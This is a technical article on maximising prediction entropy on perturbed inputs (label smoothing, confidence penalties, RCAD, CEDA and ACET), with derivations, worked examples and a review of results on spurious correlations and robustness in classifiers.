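# Maximising prediction entropy on perturbed inputs: effects on decision boundaries, robustness and spurious correlations

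## Confidence, entropy and spurious features

Maximising prediction entropy on perturbed inputs is a way of training classifiers, which assign an image, a text or a question to one of a fixed set of classes. The classifier learns the correct label of each training example in the usual way. It is also trained to give every class the same probability on altered copies of the examples, such as a photograph without its main object or a sentence with its words in random order. Researchers who use the technique hope that it will stop the classifier from relying on features that predict the label only by an accident of the training data. In some experiments the unwanted feature loses its influence, while in others it keeps its influence or the useful feature's influence weakens. Much of the difference depends on what the alteration removed.

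### From scores to entropy

A neural network that chooses among K classes computes one number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. With two classes, equal logits give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a gap of 3.9 gives roughly 0.98 and 0.02. Confidence usually means the largest of these probabilities. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two most likely classes tie, so the predicted label changes when an input crosses it.

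Ordinary training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), averaged over the training set, where y is the correct class. Cross-entropy is close to zero when the correct class has a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) explains why this leads to extreme confidence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit is p(y | x) − 1, which is negative for every finite set of logits, so gradient descent keeps raising the correct logit even after the network classifies the example correctly.

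Predictive entropy measures how evenly a single prediction spreads over the classes:

H(x) = −Σ_k p(k | x) log p(k | x)

| Prediction | Calculation (natural logarithm) | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.020 + 0.078 | 0.098 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.250 + 0.361 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.347 + 0.347 | 0.693 |

The entropy H of a prediction over K classes is at most log K, which is 0.693 for two classes. With two classes, lowering the top class's probability from 0.98 to 0.70 raises H by 0.51, and lowering it further to 0.50 adds only 0.08. A prediction can therefore have nearly maximal entropy and still clearly favour one class. H peaks exactly on the decision boundary when there are two classes, but with three classes a prediction can lie on the boundary without having maximal entropy. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.693, while the maximum is log 3, or 1.099.

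Predictive entropy differs from the entropy of a network's internal representations, which describes how widely a hidden layer's activations vary over a dataset. The two can vary independently. For example, setting every weight and bias of the last layer to zero gives every input the maximum predictive entropy, however varied the hidden activations are.

### Lower confidence on ordinary inputs

Two older techniques limit confidence on the training examples themselves. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* introduced the first, label smoothing, which mixes the usual label, where the correct class has probability 1, with the uniform distribution. The label gets weight 1 − ε and the uniform distribution gets weight ε. The usual ε is 0.1, which *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives as typical. With ten classes, this makes the target 0.91 for the correct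 class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the others by about 4.5. The smoothed loss equals (1 − ε) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus ε times the cross-entropy against a uniform label.

The 2015 paper also mentions negative entropy as another measure of distance from the uniform distribution, but reports no experiment with it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues tested it in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017). Their confidence penalty subtracts the prediction entropy H(x), multiplied by a weight β, from the cross-entropy on the same input x. They relate it to label smoothing through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the order of the two. Label smoothing penalises KL(u ‖ p), the divergence from the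 uniform distribution u to the prediction p, while the confidence penalty uses the reverse, KL(p ‖ u).

The direction matters for very small probabilities. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, to which a good network assigns a probability of 10⁻³ for "Audi" and 10⁻⁹ for "carrot". A uniform target heavily penalises the tiny carrot probability because the loss contains its logarithm. In the entropy formula, that logarithm is multiplied by 10⁻⁹, so it contributes almost nothing. Both techniques improved test results on several standard benchmarks, so a gain can be attributed to perturbed inputs only if it exceeds what lower confidence alone would bring.

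### Confidence on inputs that make little sense

The case for maximising entropy on perturbed inputs is that networks often keep their answers, and their confidence, on inputs that people find hard or impossible to interpret. In *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on questions whose answer is a span of words in a passage. When they shuffled the order of the sentences, its score for overlap with the correct answer fell only from 88.0 to 83.9 out of 100, and its predictive entropy rose only from 1.38 to 1.43. Human annotators scored 53.2 on passages with shuffled sentences.

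Part of that gap comes from the test, since the annotators could leave an answer blank. Shuffling sentences also leaves the sentence with the answer intact, so finding the answer there is not necessarily a flaw in the model. When the words in each sentence and in the question were shuffled, the model's score dropped to 26.5 and the human score to 10.8, which is a better example of a model answering where people mostly fail. Shinoda and colleagues inferred that such models don't use the features a human reader needs and rely on others, which might fail on new data.

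Entropy maximisation turns the observation into a loss. Let x̃ be the perturbed copy of x. Training minimises the average over the training set of

−log p(y | x) − λ H(x̃)

where λ sets the weight of the entropy term, and λ = 0 gives back ERM. Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, used this objective for image classifiers in a method they call Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions (RCAD). Their x̃ is the image after a large step along the gradient that raises the loss. Shinoda and colleagues used the same objective with deleted or shuffled text. The formula places no restriction on how to make x̃, and that freedom accounts for much of the variety in the results.

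A close relative, the uniform-target loss, replaces the entropy term with the cross-entropy on x̃ against a label that gives each class probability 1/K:

−log p(y | x) − λ (1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x̃)

Both versions favour a uniform prediction on x̃, but they penalise confident predictions by different amounts. For a two-class prediction of 0.98 and 0.02, the uniform-target term (with λ = 1) is 1.27 above its minimum and the entropy term is 0.60 above its own. As the confidence approaches 1, the uniform-target term grows without limit, while the entropy term never exceeds its minimum by more than 0.69.

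Adversarial training also uses altered inputs, but with the opposite aim. It teaches the model to give the original label on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a small amount chosen to raise the model's loss. RCAD takes a step about ten times as large, until the image no longer resembles the original, and lowers the model's confidence there. Such an image is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different distribution from the training data. OOD detection means flagging such inputs, and OOD generalisation means classifying them correctly. The entropy term directly trains something close to detection. Any gain in generalisation has to come indirectly, through the weights that the predictions on x and x̃ share, since a change that flattens the prediction on x̃ will usually alter the prediction on x.

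Setlur and colleagues stress that the penalty applies to predictions, whereas most regularisers act on weights or activations. Pereyra and colleagues had already argued for regularising outputs because probabilities have a natural scale, while the significance of one weight depends on the values of the others.

### Noise features and shortcuts

A core feature, such as the shape of a bird, is a property of the input that still predicts the label when the data distribution changes in the ways that matter. "Spurious" describes nearly any other feature that correlates with the label, and it has two meanings. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a correlation without a causal link may arise by chance or through a third variable, as when the phase of the moon affects both the tide and the light at night. Chance produces noise features, while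 a third variable or biased data collection produces shortcuts.

A noise feature is an artefact of a small sample and fades as the sample grows. For example, a training set might contain 20 images of 32 by 32 pixels, ten from each of two classes, with every pixel set to black or white by a fair coin toss. The pixels carry no information about the class, but each has about a 2% chance of matching the label on at least 15 of the 20 images. About 21 of the 1,024 pixels are therefore expected to look at least 75% accurate. With 200 images, the chance that a given pixel looks this accurate falls below one in a billion.

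Large datasets do not remove the danger entirely, because a network can learn a pattern from very few images. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern of random pixel values to a few training images from one class. They counted how many test images had a substantially higher predicted probability for that class when the same pattern was added to them. For the strongest random pattern, this share rose markedly with only one to three altered training images among 50,000 or more. Because the researchers planted the pattern, the experiment shows how few examples a network needs, but it gives much less evidence about how often natural noise has this effect.

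The standard example of a dataset with a shortcut is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. Shortcuts also arise in datasets that were not built to contain them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those created by sampling, such as when a signature appears mainly on pictures of one class.

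Each combination of class and background forms a group, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images in each. The last column gives the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
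| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

This classifier is right 95% of the time on data with the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all the groups, is zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a real network with ERM and obtained 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, so their network used the bird to some extent. The problem also occurs in models that were never trained on Waterbirds. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports 90.4% on average and 35.7% on the worst group for a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

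Waterbirds is still used, for example in *SwordBench* (2026), but small differences in scores on it should be treated with caution. A worst-group accuracy of 60% measured on 642 images has a standard error of almost two percentage points. Some labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three landbird species are labelled "waterbird".

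A model can rely on a shortcut and use noise features to memorise the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. The ERM network that misclassified 40% of its worst test group had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can happen, using a linear model with one core feature, one shortcut and many noise features. Given enough noise features, the model can memorise any single training example by fitting that example's own noise, without affecting its predictions on other examples. Training favours small weights, and therefore models that memorise little. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, 240 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds, whereas a model that relies on a noisy core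 feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of the whole training set.

The theorem assumes a much more imbalanced dataset than Waterbirds, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example. Under its conditions, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model without them can stay below one quarter if training weights the groups equally.

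On an ordinary test set, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, dropping a noise feature should raise accuracy, because its chance match with the labels does not recur. Dropping a shortcut may lower accuracy, since a blue background, for example, does help to identify boats when most boats are on water. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, in which relying on the spurious feature can reduce the error on data like the training set. The theory behind RCAD concerns features that are pure noise, and Setlur and colleagues report their main gains on ordinary test sets. Shinoda and colleagues looked for gains on questions from other domains, where relying on shortcuts lowers accuracy, so success on ordinary test sets does not predict success there.

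## How the entropy term moves the decision boundary

The entropy term depends only on the probabilities the model predicts for the perturbed input x̃, so it does not distinguish core features from shortcuts. It weakens a shortcut only if its gradient reaches the weights through which the shortcut acts. The outcome therefore depends on the size of that gradient and on which features remain in x̃.

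### Gradients on the logits

Changing one logit changes every probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The derivative of the softmax function is

∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j (1[j = k] − p_k)

where 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. For the entropy, this gives

∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_j (log p_j + 1) ∂p_j/∂z_k

= −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_j p_j (log p_j + 1)

= −p_k (log p_k + H)

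The last step uses the definition of H, which makes the sum equal to 1 − H. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula for entropy minimisation, where training moves the logits in the opposite direction. Pereyra and colleagues describe the gradient as a weighted deviation from the mean. Here −log p_k is larger for less probable classes, and H is its mean under the predicted distribution. Maximising entropy therefore raises the logits of classes less probable than e^(−H) and lowers those of more probable classes.

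The uniform-target loss has a simpler gradient. The derivative of log p_j with respect to z_k is 1[j = k] − p_k, and averaging its negative over the K classes gives

p_k − 1/K

With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the top logit is −m p(1 − p), where p is the top class's probability and m is the gap between the logits. The table compares the sizes of the two gradients at λ = 1.

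| Confidence on x̃ | Logit gap m | Entropy gradient | Uniform-target gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.178 | 0.200 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.076 | 0.480 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.007 | 0.499 |

The entropy gradient peaks at 0.224, at about 82% confidence, and falls towards zero as confidence rises further. When a model classifies a scrambled image with 99.9% confidence, the entropy term provides about 1/70 of the correction that the uniform-target loss does. Very confident errors on perturbed inputs can therefore persist for a long time under entropy maximisation, even though it is meant to remove them.

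Near a uniform prediction the difference disappears, because both gradients are about p_k − 1/K in size. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) shows that standard 32-bit arithmetic can round the entropy gradient to zero there. The paper adds that this may matter little when the main task favours non-uniform predictions.

Zhang, Liu and Patras (2024), in *Get Confused Cautiously*, maximise entropy to make language models forget memorised text, and argue that the smaller gradient makes training more stable than it is with a uniform target. Part of the difference in gradient size comes from scaling, because their uniform-target loss sums over the vocabulary instead of averaging, which multiplies its gradient by the vocabulary size. With averaging, the gradient on any logit stays below 1. Their method removed more memorised text from a small GPT-Neo model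 than a competing method based on label smoothing, but it also updated only selected weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

With more than two classes, the losses also differ in which logit they raise most. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. A training step on the entropy term changes their logits in the proportions −0.227, +0.185 and +0.042, so most of the increase goes to the second most likely class. A step on the uniform-target loss changes them in the proportions −0.567, +0.243 and +0.323, so the least likely class gains most. The entropy term therefore tends to move x̃ first towards the boundary between its two most likely classes.

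### The ideal solution with unlimited data

A gradient shows the direction of the next step but not where training ends. Suppose that the perturbed inputs come from a fixed distribution with density q(x), and the training inputs from one with density p(x). Let p(y | x) now stand for the true probability of label y at x, and f_y(x) for the model's prediction. If the model can represent any function, it can choose its prediction at each x separately. With the uniform target, the expected loss at x is

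−Σ_y [p(x) p(y | x) + λ q(x)/K] log f_y(x)

A weighted sum of negative logarithms is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. Dividing the weights by their total gives the ideal prediction:

f_y(x) = [p(x) p(y | x) + λ q(x)/K] / [p(x) + λ q(x)]

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves this result for outlier exposure, which applies the uniform-target loss to unrelated images. The solution is a mixture of the true label probabilities and the uniform distribution. The weight on the true probabilities is the chance that x came from the training distribution rather than the distribution of unrelated images.

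The formula adds the same amount to every class and then divides by a common factor, so the most probable class stays the most probable wherever p(x) is above zero. Increasing λq(x) relative to p(x) only brings the prediction closer to uniform. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal prediction is 0.7 and 0.3 when λq(x) equals p(x), and 0.54 and 0.46 when λq(x) is nine times p(x).

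The entropy term has no equally simple solution, but it preserves the order too. Let r = λq(x)/p(x). The ideal prediction minimises

−Σ_y p(y | x) log f_y + r Σ_y f_y log f_y

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the minimum, the quantity r log f_y − p(y | x)/f_y is the same for all classes. It rises with f_y and falls with p(y | x), so a class with a higher true probability must also get a higher predicted probability. In the example with r = 1, entropy maximisation gives 0.71 instead of 0.70. The losses differ much more where the label is certain and perturbed inputs are rare. At r = 0.1, the uniform target lowers the ideal confidence from 100% to 95.5%, while entropy maximisation leaves it at 99.995%.

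Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, relied on this property. They trained an image classifier to be unsure about 80 million unlabelled images, some of which belonged to the classes it had to recognise. Their lemma implies that training with uniform labels lowers the model's confidence on such images without changing its ideal decisions. They then recalibrated the model, because its confidence on ordinary images had become too low.

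Entropy maximisation therefore cannot remove a useful shortcut from an ideal model's decisions on the training distribution. If water really does make "waterbird" the more likely label for a blurred photograph, the ideal model gives that label with or without the extra term. An effect on spurious features has to come from one of the assumptions failing:

- **Limited capacity.** A model that uses the same weights for x and x̃ may be unable to change one prediction without the other.
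- **Finite data.** Many functions fit a finite training set, including functions that memorise noise, and the extra term can change which of them training finds. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their result is asymptotic and that convergence to the ideal solution can be infinitely slow.
- **Regions without data.** Where p(x) is zero, ordinary training puts no constraint on the prediction. If perturbed inputs occur there, the ideal prediction is uniform, and a network may carry part of that change over to nearby inputs.

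The derivation also assumes that q is fixed, but in RCAD the perturbed inputs depend on the model's gradient, so q changes with the weights.

### A worked example with two features

A small example, calculated here and not taken from a published experiment, shows how limited capacity lets the entropy term change decisions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature c, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut s agrees with it 95% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent. The model is a logistic classifier, which predicts y = +1 with probability

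σ(w_c c + w_s s), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Each feature multiplies the odds of the two labels by a fixed factor, 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the core feature and 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the shortcut. ERM with unlimited data recovers the logarithms of these factors as weights, w_c = log 9 = 2.20 and w_s = log 19 = 2.94. When the features indicate different labels, the larger weight determines the prediction, so the classifier always follows the shortcut. Its accuracy is 95%, but it drops to 5% if the shortcut agrees with the label only 5% of the time.

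Now let x̃ be a copy of x with c = 0, so that only the shortcut remains. In a linear classifier, the gradient on a weight is the gradient on the logit gap multiplied by its feature's value. The entropy term therefore shrinks w_s but has no direct effect on w_c.

The value of λ at which the weights become equal follows from the four ways in which the features can agree with the label. Both are right with probability 0.855, only the core feature with 0.045, only the shortcut with 0.095, and neither with 0.005. If both weights equal w, the features cancel out when they disagree, and the model predicts 0.5. The core weight is at its optimum when

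0.86 σ(2w) − 0.855 = −0.025

which gives σ(2w) = 0.83/0.86 and w = 1.66. At that point the cross-entropy still raises the shortcut weight with a gradient of size 0.05. The entropy term has to balance it:

λ × 1.66 × 0.840 × 0.160 = 0.05

The solution is λ = 0.224. Above this value the core feature has the larger weight and determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree, so the accuracy is 90% whether or not the shortcut reverses. The uniform-target loss has a larger gradient, so the weights become equal at a lower λ, 0.147, but at the same w.

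| Feature set to 0 in x̃ | λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Accuracy | Accuracy if the shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 5% |
| Core | 0.1 | 1.80 | 2.25 | 95% | 5% |
| Core | 0.3 | 1.65 | 1.41 | 90% | 90% |
| Core | 1 | 1.86 | 0.56 | 90% | 90% |
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.55 | 95% | 5% |
| Shortcut | 0.3 | 0.77 | 2.56 | 95% | 5% |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0.28 | 2.76 | 95% | 5% |

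At first the core weight also falls when the core feature is missing from x̃. This is because, once the shortcut weight is smaller, a large core weight increases the loss on examples where only the shortcut is right. As λ grows further, the shortcut weight approaches zero and the core weight returns to 2.20.

Setting the shortcut to 0 instead makes the entropy term shrink the core weight, so the classifier relies on the shortcut even more than ERM does. The accuracies in the table do not change, because the shortcut already determined the prediction whenever the two features disagreed. Any damage would show up only in a finer measure than accuracy, or in a problem where the core feature initially had the larger weight. Setlur and colleagues found a related failure in a linear toy problem, where a very small perturbation left most of the core feature in place and made the solution worse than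 ERM.

If x̃ is identical to x, the method becomes the confidence penalty from the previous section. Both weights shrink, but the shortcut weight stays larger at every λ. Two weights can represent the ideal prediction for all four combinations of features, so the result about preserved order applies. If both features are 0 in x̃, the prediction is already uniform and the entropy term has no effect.

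The benefit of removing the core feature also disappears if the model is slightly more flexible. Suppose it has a separately weighted third input, c²s, which equals s on every training example, where c² = 1, and 0 on every perturbed one. The model can move the whole shortcut weight of 2.94 to this input, which gives maximum entropy on x̃ and leaves its decisions on x unchanged. A deep network could do something similar by learning to detect the perturbation, for instance from the edges of a masked area. High entropy on perturbed inputs therefore does not prove that a network has stopped using the shortcut on unperturbed inputs.

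### Confidence far from the training data

In the worked example, x̃ stayed within the range of the training data. Larger perturbations raise a different problem, because many networks become more confident as inputs move away from that range. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) for an input t.

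Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the whole network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The path αx crosses finitely many regions and eventually stays in one that extends to infinity. There, every logit has the form

z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants of that region. The gap between the largest logit and any other then grows in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same v_k in any region. The two-feature classifier behaves in the same way. With c = 0, the ERM model is 95% confident at s = 1 and 99.7% confident at s = 2, although it has never encountered such a value.

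The proof needs an unbounded input space, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested the effect on images separately and tried to counter it by training for low confidence on noise, a method they called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). Half of their noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half had random pixel values. They blurred both kinds and restored the contrast. Their loss penalises the largest class log-probability on each noise image, which is lowest when the prediction is uniform. In a stronger version, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), they first searched for a nearby input on which the model was more confident and applied the penalty there.

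The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
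| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Networks trained to be unsure about noise also became less confident on house numbers, but not on photographs that resemble the training images. Test error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, at 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET. This fits the ideal solution, in which maximising entropy on perturbed inputs does not change predictions on the training data if the two never overlap. The results also suggest that training on noise is a poor way to remove shortcuts, since a network can become unsure about noise and still treat realistic images as before.

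ACET delayed the growth in confidence but did not stop it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. With ACET, the median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. ACET also reduced the share of scaled CIFAR-10 noise images that received more than 95% confidence after being moved back into the valid pixel range, from 99.9% to 3.4%. The method therefore works well within that range, although the theorem still applies outside it.

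*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that softmax probabilities saturate as an input moves away from the boundary, so that inputs at distances d and 10d can become indistinguishable. Entropy saturates too, so a longer step in the same direction can weaken the entropy term's gradient, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially while the logit gap and the feature values grow only linearly. The uniform-target loss does not have this problem.

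### Boundary thickness

Confidence near the boundary can fall without the boundary moving. Halving both weights in the two-feature classifier makes every prediction less confident without changing any decision. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure of how gradually a classifier passes from one class to another.

Their measure starts with a pair of inputs that the model assigns to different classes, i and j. Along the straight line between them, one computes the difference between the two class probabilities, g = p_i − p_j. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line on which g lies between two chosen values. Yang and colleagues usually paired a training image with an adversarial example of it and counted the part where g was between 0 and 0.75. For a linear classifier with two classes, and a line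 long enough to reach both values, the thickness is

log 7 / ‖w‖ = 1.95 / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Smaller weights make a thicker boundary. The margin, which is the distance from the training data to the boundary, is a special case of the same measure.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had the thinnest boundaries. Boundaries were thicker with standard weight decay and thickest with mixup, which trains a network on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportion. Accuracy on images with blur, noise and other corruptions increased in the same order. Thickness and robustness therefore rose together, but weight decay and mixup also change other properties of a network, so thickness may not be the cause.

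Yang and colleagues also tried to thicken the boundary deliberately. Their noisy mixup sometimes replaces one of the two images with random noise and labels the noise as an additional class, "NONE". This resembles low-confidence training on noise, except that the model can assign unfamiliar inputs to a separate class instead of spreading its probability over the real ones. Compared with ordinary mixup, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 78.5% to 83.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points on corrupted images and fell by 6.1 points on clean ones.

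Thickness is an incomplete guide to the effects of entropy maximisation. In the two-feature example, with the features treated as continuous, ERM gives a thickness of 0.53. At λ = 0.3, removing the core feature from x̃ raises the thickness to 0.90, and removing the shortcut raises it to 0.73. However, accuracy with a reversed shortcut is 90% when the core feature is removed from x̃ and 5% when the shortcut is removed.

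## Taking a large step along the loss gradient

In the two-feature example, the outcome depended on whether x̃ lost the core feature or the shortcut. RCAD instead alters each image along the gradient of the model's own loss, so what x̃ keeps depends on the model's current weights. Setlur and colleagues claim that RCAD makes a classifier unlearn spurious features. Their evidence is a theorem about linear classifiers, two artificial problems and a set of image benchmarks, and nearly all of it concerns noise features.

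### The algorithm

For each batch of training images, RCAD does the following:

1. Compute the cross-entropy on the unaltered image x with its correct label y.
2. Differentiate this loss with respect to the pixel values, holding the weights fixed. The result shows how a small change to each pixel would raise the loss.
3. Multiply this gradient by a step size α and add it to the image: x̃ = x + α ∇ₓ[−log p(y | x)].
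4. Run the network on x̃ and compute the entropy H(x̃).
5. Subtract λH(x̃) from the loss in step 1 and update the weights on the result.

The correct label determines the direction of the step, but the model gets no label for x̃. RCAD needs about five extra lines of code and no extra data. According to Setlur and colleagues, a batch takes at most 30% longer than in ordinary training. Methods that search for an adversarial example in several steps need at least five times as much computation as RCAD, which takes one step.

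The usual settings are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.02. For the smallest image benchmark, which has 2,000 training images, Setlur and colleagues used α = 1.0 and λ = 0.1. Both values of λ are low. With 100 classes, the entropy is at most log 100, or 4.61, so at λ = 0.02 the extra term changes the loss by at most about 0.09.

Setlur and colleagues justify following the gradient by citing earlier work for the view that adversarial directions consist largely of noisy features that match the label on a few samples. They also argue that a large step exaggerates these features in x̃, so maximising entropy there makes the model drop them quickly.

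### A linear model with many noise features

The theorem covers a classifier that predicts the sign of w · x, where the weight vector w has length at most 1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One core feature, x₁, follows a normal distribution with mean βy and variance σ₁², so β measures how far apart the classes are. The other d features, x₂, are noise, normally distributed around zero whatever the label. The best possible classifier puts all its weight on x₁.

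To make the analysis tractable, Setlur and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with a margin loss, max(0, γ − y w · x), which is zero once the score for the correct label reaches γ. They replace the entropy at x̃ with

exp(−|w · x̃|)

which is highest on the decision boundary and falls exponentially on either side. Instead of weighting two terms with λ, they maximise this quantity among classifiers for which at most a share ρ/2 of the training examples has a positive margin loss. Training starts from the ERM solution.

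The stand-in behaves much like entropy far from the boundary, where the logit gap m is large and entropy is close to (1 + |m|) exp(−|m|). The stand-in is steepest near the boundary, whereas the gradient of entropy is zero on the boundary and peaks at about 82% confidence. The theorem therefore describes a stronger pull towards the boundary than RCAD applies in practice.

The margin loss also simplifies the step, because its gradient with respect to the input is −yw for an example inside the margin and zero for any other. An example therefore either moves to x − αyw or stays where it is. When w has length 1, the move lowers the score for the correct label by α. If α is also at least γ, every example that moves reaches the boundary or crosses it.

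Take an example with y = +1 that has crossed. Its score is now w · x − α‖w‖², which is negative, and the gradient of the stand-in with respect to the weights is

exp(w · x − α‖w‖²) (x − 2αw)

The term −2αw appears because the step gets longer as the weights grow. For the core weight, the bracket averages roughly β − 2αw₁, which is positive if the classes are far enough apart. The noise features average zero, so their mean does not offset −2αw₂. Examples whose noise raises the score count for more, which works against this term, but the effect is smaller. It is proportional to the noise variance, and a large enough α outweighs it, so the noise weights shrink. The algorithm rescales w to length 1 after each update, so the core weight grows as the noise weights shrink.

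The step does not move examples beyond the margin, so maximising the stand-in on them lowers confidence on x itself, which pushes the core weight down. The proof therefore needs these examples to have little influence.

The conditions of the theorem follow from this mechanism. Here ≳ means "at least a constant times", and the noise variance is the largest in any direction:

- **Class separation and step size.** β ≳ α ≳ γ, and both α and β must be at least of the order of the noise variance.
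- **Margin.** γ + c₀σ_min ≥ β, where c₀ is a constant and σ_min is the smallest variance. This ensures that some examples lie inside the margin and move.
- **Sample size.** The sample must be large enough for ERM to have learnt the core feature, so that βw₁ is at least Kα for a large constant K. A second requirement grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the noise weight one is willing to accept.

Under these conditions, after a number of updates proportional to log(1/ε), the noise weights have a combined length of at most ε and the core weight is at least √(1 − ε²), with high probability. The finite-sample part of the proof by Setlur and colleagues also assumes that the core weight starts at 0.5 or above.

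An example moves only if its margin loss is positive. The constraint allows a positive loss for at most a share ρ/2 of the training set, where ρ is a bound on the test error. In the setting of the theorem, most training examples therefore never move, and the benefit comes from the minority that do.

### Twenty samples and two moons

Setlur and colleagues tried the linear model on 20 training examples with eight noise features, each with variance 1. They set β = 0.5, σ₁ = 0.1 and γ = 2.0. After 100 iterations of ERM, test accuracy had not passed 70%, and further ERM training improved only the training accuracy. They then ran 100 iterations of RCAD with α = 0.7. The core weight rose steadily to about 1, the noise weights fell to about 0, and test accuracy reached 100%. With α = 0.01, the classifier relied on noise more than the ERM solution did.

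The ERM figure is roughly as expected. Few examples can reach a margin of 2 in this problem, so ERM comes close to averaging the inputs after multiplying each by its label. The core feature averages 0.5, and the eight noise averages have a combined length of about √(8/20), or 0.63, by chance. A classifier with weights in that proportion is right about 65% of the time. The same calculation gives 89% for 200 examples and 99.9% for 2,000, so in this problem more data would remove the noise as effectively as RCAD does.

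The run's published values do not satisfy the theorem's conditions. A lemma in the proof requires α to be at least γ, but α is 0.7 and γ is 2.0. The proof also requires βw₁ to be several times α, but βw₁ cannot exceed 0.5. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the sample-size condition requires more than 10²³ examples. The final classifier also violates the constraint, because it gives every example a score of about 0.5 and so every example has a positive margin loss. These violations do not disprove the theorem, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, the run is separate evidence rather than confirmation of the theorem.

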